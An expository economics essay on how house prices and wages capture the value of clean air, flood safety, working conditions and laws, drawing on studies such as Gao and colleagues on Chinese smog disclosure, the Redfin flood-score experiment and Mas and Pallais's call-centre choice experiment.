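From 2000 the Chinese government published an air pollution index, which covered 42 cities at first and 120 by 2012. The index included sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and larger particles but not fine particles (PM2.5), which are more dangerous, and local officials could manipulate the figures. Many residents mistook smog for fog. By December 2012, 74 major cities had begun to publish real-time PM2.5 readings. Another 116 followed by the end of October 2013, and the last 177 by November 2014. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls the programme a watershed in the country's environmental regulation.

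Satellites had measured fine particles throughout, so Gao and colleagues knew how polluted each city's air was even when its residents didn't. They combined the satellite data with a survey of about 21,000 people, which recorded incomes and housing costs for 2011, 2013 and 2015. Like Freeman and colleagues, they used wind direction and distant coal-fired power plants to isolate pollution largely unrelated to the local economy.

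Before a city published its pollution readings, the median person appeared willing to pay 171 yuan a year for one microgram less of fine particles per cubic metre. Afterwards the figure was 336 yuan, which makes λ about 0.51. Publication raised real incomes (adjusted for housing costs) in cities with more than roughly 40 micrograms per cubic metre and lowered them in cleaner ones, as one would expect if workers had begun to demand extra pay for living in smog and to accept lower pay in cleaner cities.

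An earlier May 2021 draft by Gao and colleagues has nearly the same estimates, 169 and 337 yuan, but puts the shortfall at 17.5% of the true value. That can't be right, since 169 is about half of 337. The June version gives 49.1%, and the later version, *Information, Migration, and the Value of Clean Air*, keeps the estimates of 171 and 336 yuan.

There is good evidence that publication caused the rise. The government chose the order of the cities by region, administrative rank and earlier designations, and neither pollution nor other measured features of the cities changed systematically when the readings came out. When the economists randomly reassigned cities to the three waves in their data, the effect disappeared. A second method, based on the state's coal-fired winter heating north of the Huai River, also showed a significant rise.

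The recovered share of 0.51 is much less certain than the rise. The estimate behind the 171 yuan is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so incomes and housing costs may have reflected almost none of the value before publication. The 336 yuan may also be too low, which would make the share before publication lower than 0.51. People in the last wave of cities had seen the readings for only about a year by the end of 2015, and the model accounts for moving costs only roughly, based on who lacked local registration.

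The model also attributes the whole change to better knowledge of pollution levels, although newspapers and websites were teaching people about the health effects at the same time. Both kinds of learning changed people's beliefs rather than their tastes, but even perfect monitors would leave people ignorant of the health effects.

The same correction would apply to Freeman and colleagues' figure of $21.70 a year for a one-microgram reduction, which is based on where people lived in 2005. If λ was also 0.51 that year, the corrected figure would be about $43.

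### Harms that few people know about

Hausman and Stolper think that Americans, too, usually underestimate the harm from pollution, even though they have had public data on it for decades. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency had fine-particle monitors in about 610 of more than 3,000 counties, and benzene monitors in only about 140. People near a refinery can smell the sulphur compounds but may never have heard of the benzene. Many people also believe their neighbourhood is cleaner than most. In a study that Hausman and Stolper discuss, Janet Currie and colleagues (2015) found that a polluting factory lowers the value of nearby homes, but a more toxic factory doesn't lower it further.

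Errors also occur in the other direction. Researchers have argued that the public dreads nuclear accidents more than the statistics warrant, and former waste sites can keep a bad reputation after they are clean. A price difference can even make people appear to value avoiding a harm they have never heard of. Suppose a family knows nothing about the health effects of traffic fumes but pays extra to live away from a noisy motorway. An economist with data on fumes but not on noise will conclude that the family is paying for cleaner air.

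The corrections are large where economists have modelled what residents knew. Hausman and Stolper report that Lala Ma (2019) studied contaminated former industrial sites and allowed for residents learning about the contamination over time. This raised estimated willingness to pay for a one-unit reduction from $326 to $499, so the conventional estimate was about 65% of the corrected one.

Ignorance can hurt poorer households more even if everyone is equally ignorant. Suppose people think pollution from a factory is 10 units at its fence and falls by 2 units with each kilometre, when the true figures are 20 and 4. A poor family that can only afford to live one kilometre away expects 8 units and gets 16. A richer family four kilometres away expects 2 and gets 4. Both families expected half the true amount, but the poor family breathes 8 units it didn't know about and the richer one only 2. An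 observer who assumes that both families knew the facts will conclude that the poor family was willing to put up with 16 units to save on housing, when it had knowingly accepted only 8.

### Flood maps that few buyers consult

American flood maps are public, so any buyer can find out whether a home is officially at risk. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) marks the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and buyers there who take out a federally backed mortgage must have flood insurance. But in a Colorado survey of homeowners in these floodplains, only 8% had learned of the risk before making an offer. About 69% said they would have changed their offer if they had known the risk and the price of insurance.

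Hino and Burke (2021), in *The effect of information about climate risk on property values*, cite that survey and measure how much the maps affect prices. FEMA redraws the maps from time to time, so Hino and Burke could compare sales of the same house before and after a new map put it in the floodplain. Across 5.65 million sales, being mapped into the floodplain lowered a house's price by an estimated 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.2% fall to a 0.1% rise. When they compared different houses instead, floodplain homes sold for 1.7% more, probably because people like living near water.

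Hino and Burke judged the size of the 2.1% discount by comparing it with the cost of fully insuring a home. For example, an extra $1,000 a year in premiums, paid indefinitely, is equivalent to paying 1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000 today if buyers discount future costs at 5% a year. At 3% the figure is about $33,300, and at 7% it is about $14,300. Using actual insurance rates, Hino and Burke estimate that well-informed buyers would pay between 4.7% and 10.6% less for a floodplain home. The observed discount is 20–45% of that, and its confidence interval runs from zero to about 90% of the 4.7% estimate.

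The discount was larger when buyers were likely to know more. Some states make sellers disclose whether a home is in the floodplain, whether it has flooded and whether it has flood insurance. The discount was 4.1% in states that require all three, but the difference from states that require none is statistically significant only without Florida, where 16% of single-family houses are in the floodplain. Businesses paid 6.9% less for floodplain homes, and other buyers 1.8% less. Companies that buy houses professionally presumably check the flood maps, but they also don't get the benefit of living by the river, so the gap may not be entirely due to information.

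Changes in disclosure laws allow cleaner comparisons. States introduced seller disclosure in different years, and Lee (2021), in *Adaptation to Natural Disasters by Better Information*, used this variation to find that disclosure lowered prices in high-risk areas by 4%. In 2019 Texas began to require sellers to disclose that a home was in a moderate-risk flood zone, and made all flood disclosures more prominent. McClain and Mota (2024), in *The impact of 2019 changes to Texas' flood disclosure requirements*, found that prices in 500-year flood zones, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 0.2%, then fell by 4.2% relative to prices outside flood zones. Federal law doesn't require flood insurance in these zones, so the cost of compulsory insurance is unlikely to explain the fall.

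If buyers pay too little attention to flooding, floodplain homes cost more than they should. Hino and Burke put the excess at $43.8 billion for single-family homes in mapped floodplains, with a range of $26.0 billion to $85.4 billion depending on the discount rate. Jesse Gourevitch and colleagues estimated in 2023 that homes exposed to flooding were overvalued by $121–237 billion, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *US Housing Market Overvalued by $200 Billion Due to Unpriced Climate Risks*. The two estimates may differ partly because of the choice of flood map. Some of Gourevitch's co-authors work at the First Street Foundation, a non-profit whose flood model also covers heavy rainfall and future climate change. That model shows about 1.7 times as many properties at a 1% yearly risk as FEMA's maps do.

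### An experiment with 17.5 million house hunters

In 2020, the property website and estate agency Redfin tested what buyers do when they learn about flood risk. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which Redfin randomly divided 17,455,506 users into two groups for 12 weeks from October. One group saw a flood score from First Street on every listing, from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme), along with the chance of a flood over the next 30 years. The other group saw the same listings without the score. Redfin put the score about two-thirds of the way down the page, didn't advertise it and gave users no way to filter by it. Sellers didn't know about the experiment.

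Most of the analysis covers the 1.3 million registered users, because Redfin could keep them in the same group on all their devices. On average, the score made no significant difference to which homes they viewed, which isn't surprising, since most people weren't considering homes that were likely to flood. Among users who had mostly been viewing homes with severe or extreme risk, those who could see the score then viewed homes with scores 4.7% lower than the control group did. By the ninth week the difference was 11.8%. They looked in areas that were slightly worse for cycling, but they didn't view smaller homes or change their price range.

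The effect on offers was much larger. Users from this high-risk group who saw the score made offers on homes with flood scores 57% lower than in the control group, and the homes they bought had scores 59% lower. They were no less likely to make an offer, and they made their first one in 7% fewer days. The 57% estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true effect could be far smaller. But the effect went in the same direction at every stage, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything except the score. The response was similar in counties that voted for Biden and those that voted for Trump.

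Measuring the effect on prices was harder because Redfin had randomized users, not homes. But by chance, the share of viewers who could see the flood score varied from home to home. If 50 people from the group with scores and 100 from the group without them looked at a house, a third of its viewers in the experiment could see its flood score. Fairweather and colleagues checked whether homes with a larger share of such viewers sold for less relative to their asking price.

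Across all listings, the researchers found no significant effect. Among high-risk homes away from the waterfront, going from no informed Redfin viewers to all of them being informed lowered the sale price by $6,800, or 1.7%. For high-risk homes outside FEMA's risk zones, the price fell by $5,300, or 1.3%. Prices did not change significantly for waterfront homes or homes that FEMA already classed as risky. This pattern makes sense, because buyers can suspect that a riverside house might flood without seeing a score. But effects that appear only in some subgroups can easily arise by chance. The trial's entry in a public registry, Metcalfe's *Expecting Climate Change* (2024), dates from more than three years after the experiment ended, so it can't show that the researchers had chosen these subgroups in advance.

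Fairweather and colleagues also estimate the effect on price if every buyer in the market saw the score. Redfin had about 20% of the market and 40% of its users were in the experiment, so the score could have reached at most 8% of the market for any home. Dividing $6,800 by 0.08 gives $85,000, or 21% of the price. This assumes that informing the last few buyers has the same effect as informing the first few, which is doubtful. Informing the first few may have little effect, because an uninformed bidder can still win at the old price. Once everyone knows the risk, the home may go to whoever minds flooding least, which would limit the fall in price.

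The economists find the $85,000 figure plausible because the average flood claim under the federal insurance programme was $66,000. But a claim is paid only after a flood, and most homes don't flood in most years. At a 5% discount rate, paying $85,000 to avoid $66,000 of damage would be worthwhile only if that damage happened about once every 16 years. Some of the riskiest homes may flood that often, but a 1% yearly risk would justify a discount of only about $13,000.

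### Flood labels and poorer buyers

After the experiment, Redfin showed the scores to everyone, and other large property websites also adopted First Street's data. In *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure*, Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu (2026) compared homes on either side of the cutoffs between risk categories. Homes just above the cutoff for "extreme" risk are hardly more likely to flood than those just below it, which are labeled "severe", but the "extreme" homes sold for 3.3% less and took a week longer to sell.

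The 3.3% is much smaller than the 21%, but the two figures measure different things. The 21% is the predicted effect of giving buyers a high-risk home's score when they would otherwise know nothing about its risk. The 3.3% is the effect of a worse label on buyers who would have seen a warning anyway. This smaller effect is good evidence that information affects prices, but it doesn't measure willingness to pay to avoid flooding, because the risk is almost the same on both sides of the cutoff between labels.

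The labels also changed who bought the homes. Buyers of "extreme" homes had 5.3% lower incomes, were older and were more likely to use mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which often go to people with small deposits. Using a model of housing choice, Billings and colleagues concluded that lower prices explain most of the shift to poorer buyers, and that differences in how much people mind flooding explain less. A poorer family that buys one of these homes may dislike flood risk as much as a richer one but need the discount more. An observer who ignored the family's budget would wrongly conclude that it cared less about being flooded.

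### Other reasons for a small flood discount

Some of the gap between the observed discount and the cost of insurance may come from government subsidies rather than ignorance. If flood insurance is subsidized, a buyer who knows the risk will still pay more for the home. In the earlier example, a subsidy that cuts the extra premium from $1,000 to $400 a year would reduce the discount from $20,000 to $8,000. The recovered share, measured against the unsubsidized cost, would then be 0.4 even if every buyer were fully informed. Hino and Burke used unsubsidized rates for their benchmark, so subsidies could explain part of the gap they found. But they also found that the discount barely changed after a law set out to end many of the subsidies, which suggests that subsidies aren't the main reason it is so small.

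Disaster aid could have a similar effect. Only about 30% of floodplain households have flood insurance, and the others may expect the government to help them rebuild. Buyers who expect aid to cover half of their losses will reasonably discount the price by only half as much. The Redfin experiment avoids both problems, because users in the two groups faced the same insurance rates and could expect the same aid. It shows that missing information changes what people buy, but not how much of the gap in Hino and Burke's data is due to missing information.

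Buyers may also know what the maps and scores show and disagree with them. USC Dornsife reports that a California listing service called the First Street data on the property website Zillow inaccurate, while First Street's founder said the data had proved highly accurate in the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025. Fairweather and colleagues mention a survey experiment in which homeowners who underestimated their flood risk did not change their minds when they saw First Street's figures. Hino and Burke note that even a few optimists can keep prices high, because a seller can wait for one of them to make an offer. The discount is then weak evidence of what the other buyers believe or how much they want to avoid a flood. Fairweather, Redfin's chief economist, told Brookings (2026) that it was still hard to see climate risk in house prices without looking at a very local level.

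The flood benchmark is also uncertain. For smog, Gao and colleagues compared what people paid before and after they had the facts, so both figures came from people's own choices. The flood benchmark is the cost of insuring the building, which may differ from what people would pay for safety. Insurance can pay for new floors and wiring, but it doesn't make up for months in temporary housing or lost family photographs. If well-informed buyers would also pay to avoid those losses, the benchmark is too low, and prices reflect an even smaller share of the value of avoiding floods than 20–45%.

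## Working conditions in wages

Workers usually know whether their job involves night shifts or heavy lifting, whereas home buyers often haven't heard of the flood map. Wages should therefore reflect working conditions better than house prices reflect flood risk. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the advantages and disadvantages of different jobs in the same area tend towards equality, so an unpleasant job must pay more than a pleasant one that needs the same skills. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe employment as a tied sale, in which the worker sells labour and simultaneously buys the features of the job. If a warehouse pays $42,000 a year for the day shift and $46,000 for the same work at night, its day workers are in effect paying $4,000 a year to avoid working at night.

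For many bad working conditions, economists find little or no wage premium, or find that jobs with better conditions pay more. The main exception is the risk of being killed at work.

### The value of a statistical life

Dangerous jobs usually pay more than safer jobs that are otherwise similar. Estimates vary a lot, but according to Neri, in *Labor & Personnel Economics*, a set of lecture slides for 2025/26, a typical finding is that an extra 0.001 in the yearly probability of a fatal injury goes with $7,600 more in annual earnings (in 2007 dollars). Among 1,000 workers who each accept that extra risk, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive

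1,000 × $7,600 = $7.6 million

Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is the premium divided by the risk, $7,600 / 0.001, or $7.6 million. The calculation adds up the premiums of enough workers that one death is expected among them. Each worker has accepted a small risk for a modest sum, and none has agreed to die for $7.6 million.

Governments use the figure to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Suppose better crash barriers would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 2 million drivers. They would prevent 20 deaths a year on average, worth 20 × $7.6 million, or $152 million, so they would be worth installing if they cost $100 million a year. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023), a review of the field, gives the evaluation of public health and safety policies as one of the two main examples of how economists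 apply wage premiums.

Even here, estimates vary widely. *Compensating differentials in experimental labor markets* (Carpenter, Matthews and Robbett, 2017) cites a 2012 study by Thomas Kniesner and colleagues whose estimates ran from $6 million to $26 million, and the confidence interval for the lowest included zero. At those values, the barriers would be worth between $120 million and $520 million a year, so a version that cost $300 million could pass or fail depending on the estimate. As with smog, the figure will also be too low if people underestimate the danger.

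The wage premium for dangerous work appears only when economists compare similar workers. Neri points out that professors, bankers and lawyers earn more than miners and truck drivers and also have much safer workplaces. A simple comparison of their wages would suggest that people accept lower pay in order to do more dangerous work.

### Pleasant jobs that also pay more

For other working conditions, controlling for workers' measured characteristics is often not enough. The economist Charles Brown's 1980 review found some clear support for the theory but also an "uncomfortable number of exceptions", a phrase quoted by *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*. More recent data have the same problem. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) compared earnings among 27,030 workers in an American government survey, controlling for education, age, hours and family circumstances.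 Workers who could vary when they started or finished work earned about 6% more than those who couldn't, and those with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10% more. Those whose schedules changed from week to week earned about 8% less. Taken literally, these figures mean that workers accept lower pay in order to have an unpredictable schedule.

The estimates are also unstable. When Mas and Pallais compared workers within the same industry, the penalty for an unpredictable schedule fell to about 3%. Among the 306 people in telephone jobs, comparing within industries raised the apparent reward for working from home from 3% to 37%.

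A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let v be the value of an amenity to workers, in dollars a year, and let the total value of a job be its wage plus v if the job has the amenity. Let b be the average difference in total value between jobs with the amenity and jobs without it. Since the wage is the total value minus whatever the amenity is worth,

average wage with the amenity − average wage without it = b − v

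The theory assumes that b is zero, because similar workers should end up with equally good jobs overall. The wage gap is then −v, so an economist can read the value from it. If b is positive, the economist infers a value of v − b, and the recovered share is 1 − b/v. The wage gap disappears when b equals v and has the wrong sign when b is larger than v.

The best-known reason for a positive b is that some workers are more productive than others in ways that economists can't measure. Productive workers can get better jobs, and they take part of their reward as better conditions instead of higher pay. Hae-shin Hwang, Robert Reed and Carlton Hubbard described this bias in 1992.

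Suppose every worker values four weeks of paid leave at $4,000 a year. Half the workers can get jobs with a total value of $40,000 and the other half, who are more productive, can get jobs worth $48,000. Most of the productive workers choose jobs with leave, and most of the others choose jobs without it:

| | Wage without leave | Wage with leave |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive workers | $40,000 (three in four) | $36,000 (one in four) |
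| More productive workers | $48,000 (one in four) | $44,000 (three in four) |
| Average wage | $42,000 | $42,000 |

Every worker with leave has given up $4,000 for it, yet the average wage is the same with and without leave. An economist who can't tell the two types of worker apart will conclude that leave is worth nothing to workers. In this example, the bias b is half the productivity gap between the two types. With a gap of $4,000, the economist would estimate leave at half its true value. With a gap of $12,000, jobs with leave would pay $2,000 more than jobs without it, so workers would seem to dislike leave.

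Better-paid Americans have better working conditions. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, surveyed a representative sample of workers and found that 64% of the best-paid fifth could work from home at least some of the time, compared with 23% of the worst-paid fifth. Only 8% of the best-paid fifth did heavy physical work, compared with 26% of the worst-paid. Workers at the 90th percentile earned about 5.4 times as much per hour as those at the 10th. When they added the value of working conditions to wages, using estimates described below, the ratio rose to about 6.2. If good conditions mainly made up for low pay, the ratio should have fallen.

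### Slow job searches and generous employers

Workers with identical skills can also end up with jobs of very different value, because finding a job takes time and luck. People hear about a few vacancies at a time and can't hold out for the ideal one. The theory assumes instead that someone with low pay and no leave will quickly move to a better job, which forces bad employers to improve their offers.

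In an extreme case, everyone has to take the first job they find, and employers that offer leave pay the same on average as those that don't. Workers with leave are then better off by its full value, so b equals v and the recovered share is zero, however much people care about leave. When workers have several offers to choose from, part of the premium returns, because they will turn down a job without leave unless it pays well. Economists call these limits on job choice search frictions. Maestas and colleagues cite the standard reference, Bonhomme and Jolivet's *The Pervasive Absence of Compensating Differentials* (2009), as evidence that frictions can cause a sizeable bias. Search frictions resemble the moving costs that keep the value of clean air out of house prices, but they also affect people who never leave their city.

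Some employers also offer both better pay and better conditions. A profitable firm may pay above the going rate and let people work from home, perhaps to keep its staff from leaving. If most jobs with good conditions are at such firms, b is positive even among workers of equal skill and luck.

Economists can deal with differences in skill by following the same people from job to job. If a worker's productivity stays the same, it can't explain why her wage changed when she gained paid leave. Lavetti's review concludes that this approach reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but drew attention to other biases, because people don't change jobs at random. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 without leave and values leave at $4,000. She will accept any job with leave that pays more than $36,000. If such offers are spread evenly between $36,000 and $44,000, the accepted ones pay $40,000 on average,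 and leave again seems to be free. Voluntary moves to jobs without leave make it seem worth more than it is, since no one who values it at $4,000 gives it up for a smaller raise. But many people who lose their leave have been laid off and had to take a worse job with lower pay, and Carpenter and colleagues note that economists often can't tell whether a job change was voluntary.

Data that cover both workers and their employers can give better estimates. In *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (2018), Lavetti and Schmutte used records of every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010 to estimate the premium for dangerous work. The usual methods of following workers between jobs made the downward bias worse. They argue that controlling for unmeasured differences between workplaces solves this, because a generous employer's high wages then aren't mistaken for the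 effect of safety. Lavetti's review also discusses studies that use nearly random changes in working conditions, which serve the same purpose as the distant power plants that helped economists value clean air.

### Premiums in laboratory labour markets

If the theory is right and these complications are hiding the premium, it should appear in a market without them. Carpenter and colleagues set up 15 small labour markets with 90 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each market had four workers and two managers, one running a safe firm and the other a risky firm. In each of 15 rounds, workers had one minute to solve as many addition problems as they could. The managers offered a piece rate for each correct answer and kept 100 points minus that rate. Workers at the risky firm had a 25% chance of losing all their pay for the round. Anyone could instead work alone for 40 points per answer.

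In almost every session, the risky firm soon had to pay more than the safe one, and the gap persisted, but it was smaller than the risk seemed to justify. If the safe firm pays 60 points per answer, a worker who cares only about average earnings needs 60 / 0.75 = 80 from the risky firm. On average, the risky firms paid less than this benchmark, even though nearly 90% of the workers were neutral or averse to risk. Commuting may partly explain this, because each worker lived near one of the firms and had to pay to work at the other. After accounting for that cost, about 80% of the workers chose the firm with the higher expected earnings.

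The researchers varied the commuting cost to see how mobility affects the premium. Workers commuted 16% of the time when a commute cost 100 points and 43% of the time when it cost 10, and the premium was smaller at the lower cost. Workers who minded risk least moved to the risky firm, so it no longer had to pay enough to attract the cautious ones. The researchers estimate that this sorting removed between a quarter and a third of the premium.

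Their theoretical model leads to a more surprising result. Write P for the price a firm gets for each worker's output and W for what a worker can earn at home. Workers' dislike of risk is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, r. If no one can commute, the risky firm makes the most profit by paying an expected premium of

(P − W) / 2

The size of the risk does not appear in this formula. With P at 100 and W at 40, the premium is 30 points whether the risk is moderate or severe, as long as some local workers still refuse the job. A more severe risk reduces the number of people who work at the firm but does not change its wage. An observer looking only at wages in such a market would learn nothing about how much workers dislike the risk.

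If commuting is free, the premium becomes

r · σ² / 6

where σ² is the variance of pay at the risky firm, so a larger risk now does mean a larger premium. But a worker with average dislike of risk would need r · σ² / 4 to accept the risky job. The premium is two-thirds of that, because it only has to satisfy the marginal worker, who in this model minds risk less than the average person does.

Carpenter and colleagues also used the experiment to test how incomplete data affects estimates of the premium. They had measured each worker's attitude to risk beforehand. When they left those measurements out of the analysis, they underestimated the premium by almost 25%. When they used the average risk in a sector instead of each firm's own risk, they overestimated it by a wide margin. The workers were students adding up numbers for an hour, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to real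 labour markets. But the experiment shows that a premium can arise from the process Smith described, and that missing data alone can distort estimates of it.

### Asking people to choose between two jobs

Researchers can also offer people pairs of jobs and set the pay and conditions at random. Good conditions then no longer go together with high pay, so unmeasured skill and generous employers can't distort estimates of how much people value those conditions. But people may choose differently when no real job depends on the answer.

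Mas and Pallais reduced this problem by putting the choice into a real job application. In 2016 they recruited staff for a national call centre through advertisements in 68 American metropolitan areas. About 7,000 applicants saw descriptions of two positions and said which they would choose. One was a standard office job, nine to five on weekdays. The other differed in one or more respects, such as the option to work from home. The hourly pay of the two positions differed by a random amount of up to $5. Mas and Pallais didn't tell applicants that these exact jobs existed, and they promised that the choice would not affect hiring.

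The average applicant would have given up 8% of pay for the option to work from home, and 20% to avoid a job in which the employer set the schedule a week ahead, possibly including evenings and weekends. Nearly 40% would have refused that job even if it had paid 25% more than the standard one. Most applicants placed no value on choosing their own hours, though a minority valued it highly. When Mas and Pallais surveyed a representative sample of Americans about similar choices, the answers were very close to the applicants'.

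About a quarter of the applicants weren't paying attention. For example, 13% chose a job whose description said that it was unavailable. If inattentive people choose at random, then twice as many were inattentive, since half of them would have picked the available job by luck. Mas and Pallais corrected for this with the formula

P = (Y − α) / (1 − 2α)

where Y is the share of applicants who chose the job with the amenity, α is the share who chose the worse job by accident, and P is the share of attentive people who preferred the amenity. With α at 0.145, an observed share of 80% becomes 92%, while 50% stays at 50%. The correction therefore matters a lot for estimates of how many people have extreme tastes, but hardly changes the average.

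The call-centre results also show how far a market price can differ from the average person's valuation. About 10% of hourly workers have arrangements to work from home. If those are the people who value it most, the marginal worker is at the 90th percentile of valuations and, according to the experiment, would give up 21% of pay. In a market that worked as the theory assumes, jobs at home would therefore pay 21% less than office jobs, even though the average worker values the option at only 8% of pay. In the government survey, jobs at home paid about 10% more than office jobs.

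Maestas and colleagues covered a much wider range of conditions. In 2015 and 2016 they gave 1,815 workers ten pairs of imaginary jobs each. Most pairs were based on the worker's own job, with two conditions changed at random and pay set at between 75% and 125% of the worker's current wage. The economists then fitted the Boltzmann choice model, with a coefficient β for each condition and δ for the logarithm of the wage. A worker is indifferent between having the condition and keeping the full wage when the share of pay given up is

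1 − exp(−β/δ)

The average worker would give up 9.0% of pay to set their own schedule, 4.1% to be able to work from home, and 4.4% for a relaxed pace instead of a fast one. Replacing heavy physical work with moderate activity was worth 14.9%, and replacing it with sitting most of the day was worth 12.0%. Frequent chances to do something good for the community were worth 3.9%. The most valuable condition was paid leave, at 16.4% of pay for 10 days and 23.0% for 20 days.

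Some of these values look high. Twenty days of leave is about 8% of the working year, yet workers said they would give up nearly three times that share of their pay for it. Maestas and colleagues suggest that workers also value being able to take time off without losing their job. People may also be less careful with hypothetical pay than with real pay.

The formula used by Maestas and colleagues implies that a worker would give up 56.1% of pay to move from a job with all the worst conditions to one with all the best. Someone earning $50,000 in the worst job would be just as well off earning about $22,000 in the best. Maestas and colleagues describe the move as equivalent to a 56% raise, but pay in the worst job would have to rise by 1 / 0.439 − 1, or about 128%, to make it as good as the best. The 56.1% figure is an extrapolation, since each pair of jobs usually differed in only two conditions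 and pay. It fell to 53% when the economists allowed for some conditions mattering more in combination.

An ordinary wage regression on the same 1,815 people, using their actual jobs, often gave estimates with the opposite sign to those from the choices. This is the clearest demonstration of the problem, because the workers are the same in both cases and so their tastes can't explain the difference. But the regression controlled for only a few characteristics, such as age and education, and a better one might have produced estimates closer to those from the choices.

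The workers' later jobs give some support to the choice experiment. Maestas and colleagues contacted the workers again in 2018. Among those who had a relaxed job in 2015, the people who still had one had valued it at 8.4% of pay, compared with 1.1% for those who no longer did. Working from home and training showed a similar pattern. But among people who started without a desirable condition, those who later gained it had not valued it significantly more than the rest. That may mean the answers were partly unreliable, or that people who wanted a condition had trouble finding a job that offered it.

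The two sets of estimates agree less closely than they appear to. Maestas and colleagues compare their 9.0% for setting one's own schedule with the 20% of wages that call-centre applicants would give up to avoid schedules set by the employer. But the applicants were avoiding evening and weekend work, and most didn't value control over their hours once they had a normal working week. *Balancing the rota*, a choice experiment with registered nurses, also found that the timing of shifts mattered more than their predictability. The nurses wanted about 29% more pay to work only nights instead of only days, 21% more to have no whole weekends off instead of at least two, and only about 6% more to work unpredictable shifts.

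### Sexual harassment and the jobs people avoid

Sexual harassment is a working condition that differs between people in the same workplace. In *Sexual Harassment and Gender Inequality in the Labor Market*, Folke and Rickne (2022) combined a national survey of Swedish workers with official records of their wages. According to their 2023 research brief, women suffer three times as much harassment from managers and colleagues as men do, and the risk for women rises with the share of men in the workplace. Men face a higher risk where most of their colleagues are women.

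Workplaces with more than 80% men also pay 9% more for the same work than those with 80% women, according to Stockholm University's *Sexual harassment causes more gender segregation in jobs and larger wage inequality*. Men in these workplaces receive the higher pay too, although their risk of harassment is low, which suggests that the extra pay is not a premium that compensates women for that risk. An earlier working paper by Rickne and Folke compared people within the same workplace and found that those at high risk of harassment had lower wages.

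One likely reason is that employers don't need to pay a premium. A firm where 80% of the staff are men can fill most vacancies with men, who are the marginal workers and so set the market wage. To compensate only the women, it would have to pay them more than men for the same job. The comparison within workplaces isn't conclusive, since harassers may target junior staff, who earn less for other reasons. That would make b positive again and could hide a small premium.

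Better evidence that people mind the risk of harassment comes from a survey experiment by Folke and Rickne. People chose between hypothetical jobs, some of them in workplaces where harassment had occurred. Respondents tended to reject these workplaces only when the victim was of their own sex. In the Swedish data, people who reported harassment were less satisfied with their jobs, more likely to say they intended to quit, and more likely to leave.

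FREE Policy Briefs (2026) describes harassment as a hidden cut in the total pay of whichever sex is in the minority. Suppose a woman could earn 9% more at a male-dominated firm but considers the risk of harassment there as bad as losing 12% of her pay. She will turn down the raise, and an economist who doesn't know about the harassment may conclude that she cares less about money than her male colleagues do. Her dislike of harassment affects where she works and what she earns, even though no employer pays a premium to make up for the risk.

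## Abortion rights and other laws in rents, house prices and wages

People can't buy a law, but they can move to a place where it applies, as they can for clean air or a good school. Malani (2008), in *Valuing Laws as Local Amenities*, proposed valuing laws the same way as these other amenities. He measures a law's worth to the marginal mover as the rise in housing prices plus the fall in wages, the two terms of the Rosen–Roback formula. In the long run, builders add homes and firms add jobs, so he would then use the total value of residential land instead.

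### Malani's case for pricing laws

Legal scholars usually judge a law by the behaviour its drafters wanted to change, such as whether a three-strikes law reduced homicides. The answer doesn't show how much people value the reduction, and it misses any effect nobody thought to measure. A register of sex offenders might make parents less anxious even if it prevents no crimes, and running it takes up police time. People choosing where to live can weigh all of this, so prices should reflect the law's net effect. Prices also put every law on one scale, so a legislature could compare a ban on concealed weapons with a school choice law, even though one affects deaths and the other test scores.

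Malani explains the mechanism with four people. A and B live in State One, which passes a law, while C and D live in State Two, which doesn't. The law is worth $4 to A, $2 to B, $3 to C and $1 to D, and their homes are otherwise alike. C offers B $3 more than the old price. B accepts, since the law is worth only $2 to her, and moves to State Two. Homes in State One now cost $3 more. (Any price between $2 and $3 would suit both B and C, but in a large population that range shrinks to almost nothing.)

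Multiplying $3 by the two homes gives $6, but the law is worth $7 to A and C, who now live under it. Malani treats the estimate as a lower bound because the price reflects C's valuation, and everyone else who chooses to live in the state values the law at least as much. B also gains $1, even though she doesn't live under the law, because she owned a home when it passed.

The evidence on clean air suggests that moving costs could keep much of a law's value out of prices. Malani expects these costs to matter little, because some people, such as new graduates, will move anyway and face no extra cost in choosing the state with the better law. Owners can also raise their asking prices as soon as a law passes, before anyone has moved. But much of the moving cost that Bayer and colleagues estimated came from living far from one's birthplace, and a graduate from Texas who takes a job in Oregon still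 bears that cost.

The method fails entirely for some laws. An amnesty for unpaid taxes may be worth thousands of dollars to residents who owe money, but it offers newcomers nothing and so gives them no reason to bid more for homes. Malani advises against using prices to value such laws.

### Estimates for four types of American law

Malani tried the method on national surveys of housing and wages from 1981 to 1999. He compared changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that didn't. His introduction lists five types of law, including abortion access and divorce, but his estimates cover a slightly different set of four: car insurance rules, limits on an employer's freedom to dismiss workers, health insurance mandates, and reforms that restrict injury lawsuits. For a renter who works full time, the monthly value of a law is

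change in monthly rent − 4 × change in weekly wage

One of the employment laws protects workers against dismissal in bad faith. Where states adopted it, rents were $74.88 a month lower and wages $13.25 a week higher, so its value comes to −74.88 − 4 × 13.25, or about −$128 a month. Malani calls this figure too high to believe but argues that neither chance nor a flawed model is likely to explain it. Only two of his totals for 13 laws differ from zero at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about one. It also seems at least as likely that the model is flawed as that the law costs each working renter more than $1,500 a year.

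The wage term is also hard to interpret. Laws that made insurers cover mental health as fully as physical health hardly changed rents, but weekly wages fell by about $10, so by this measure the laws are worth $38 a month. But a mandate that raises employers' costs could lower wages even if workers saw no benefit in it. Malani replies that workers would then leave and rents would fall too. His reply is right in theory, but it depends on people moving, and neither his rent nor his wage estimate for these laws is statistically distinguishable from zero.

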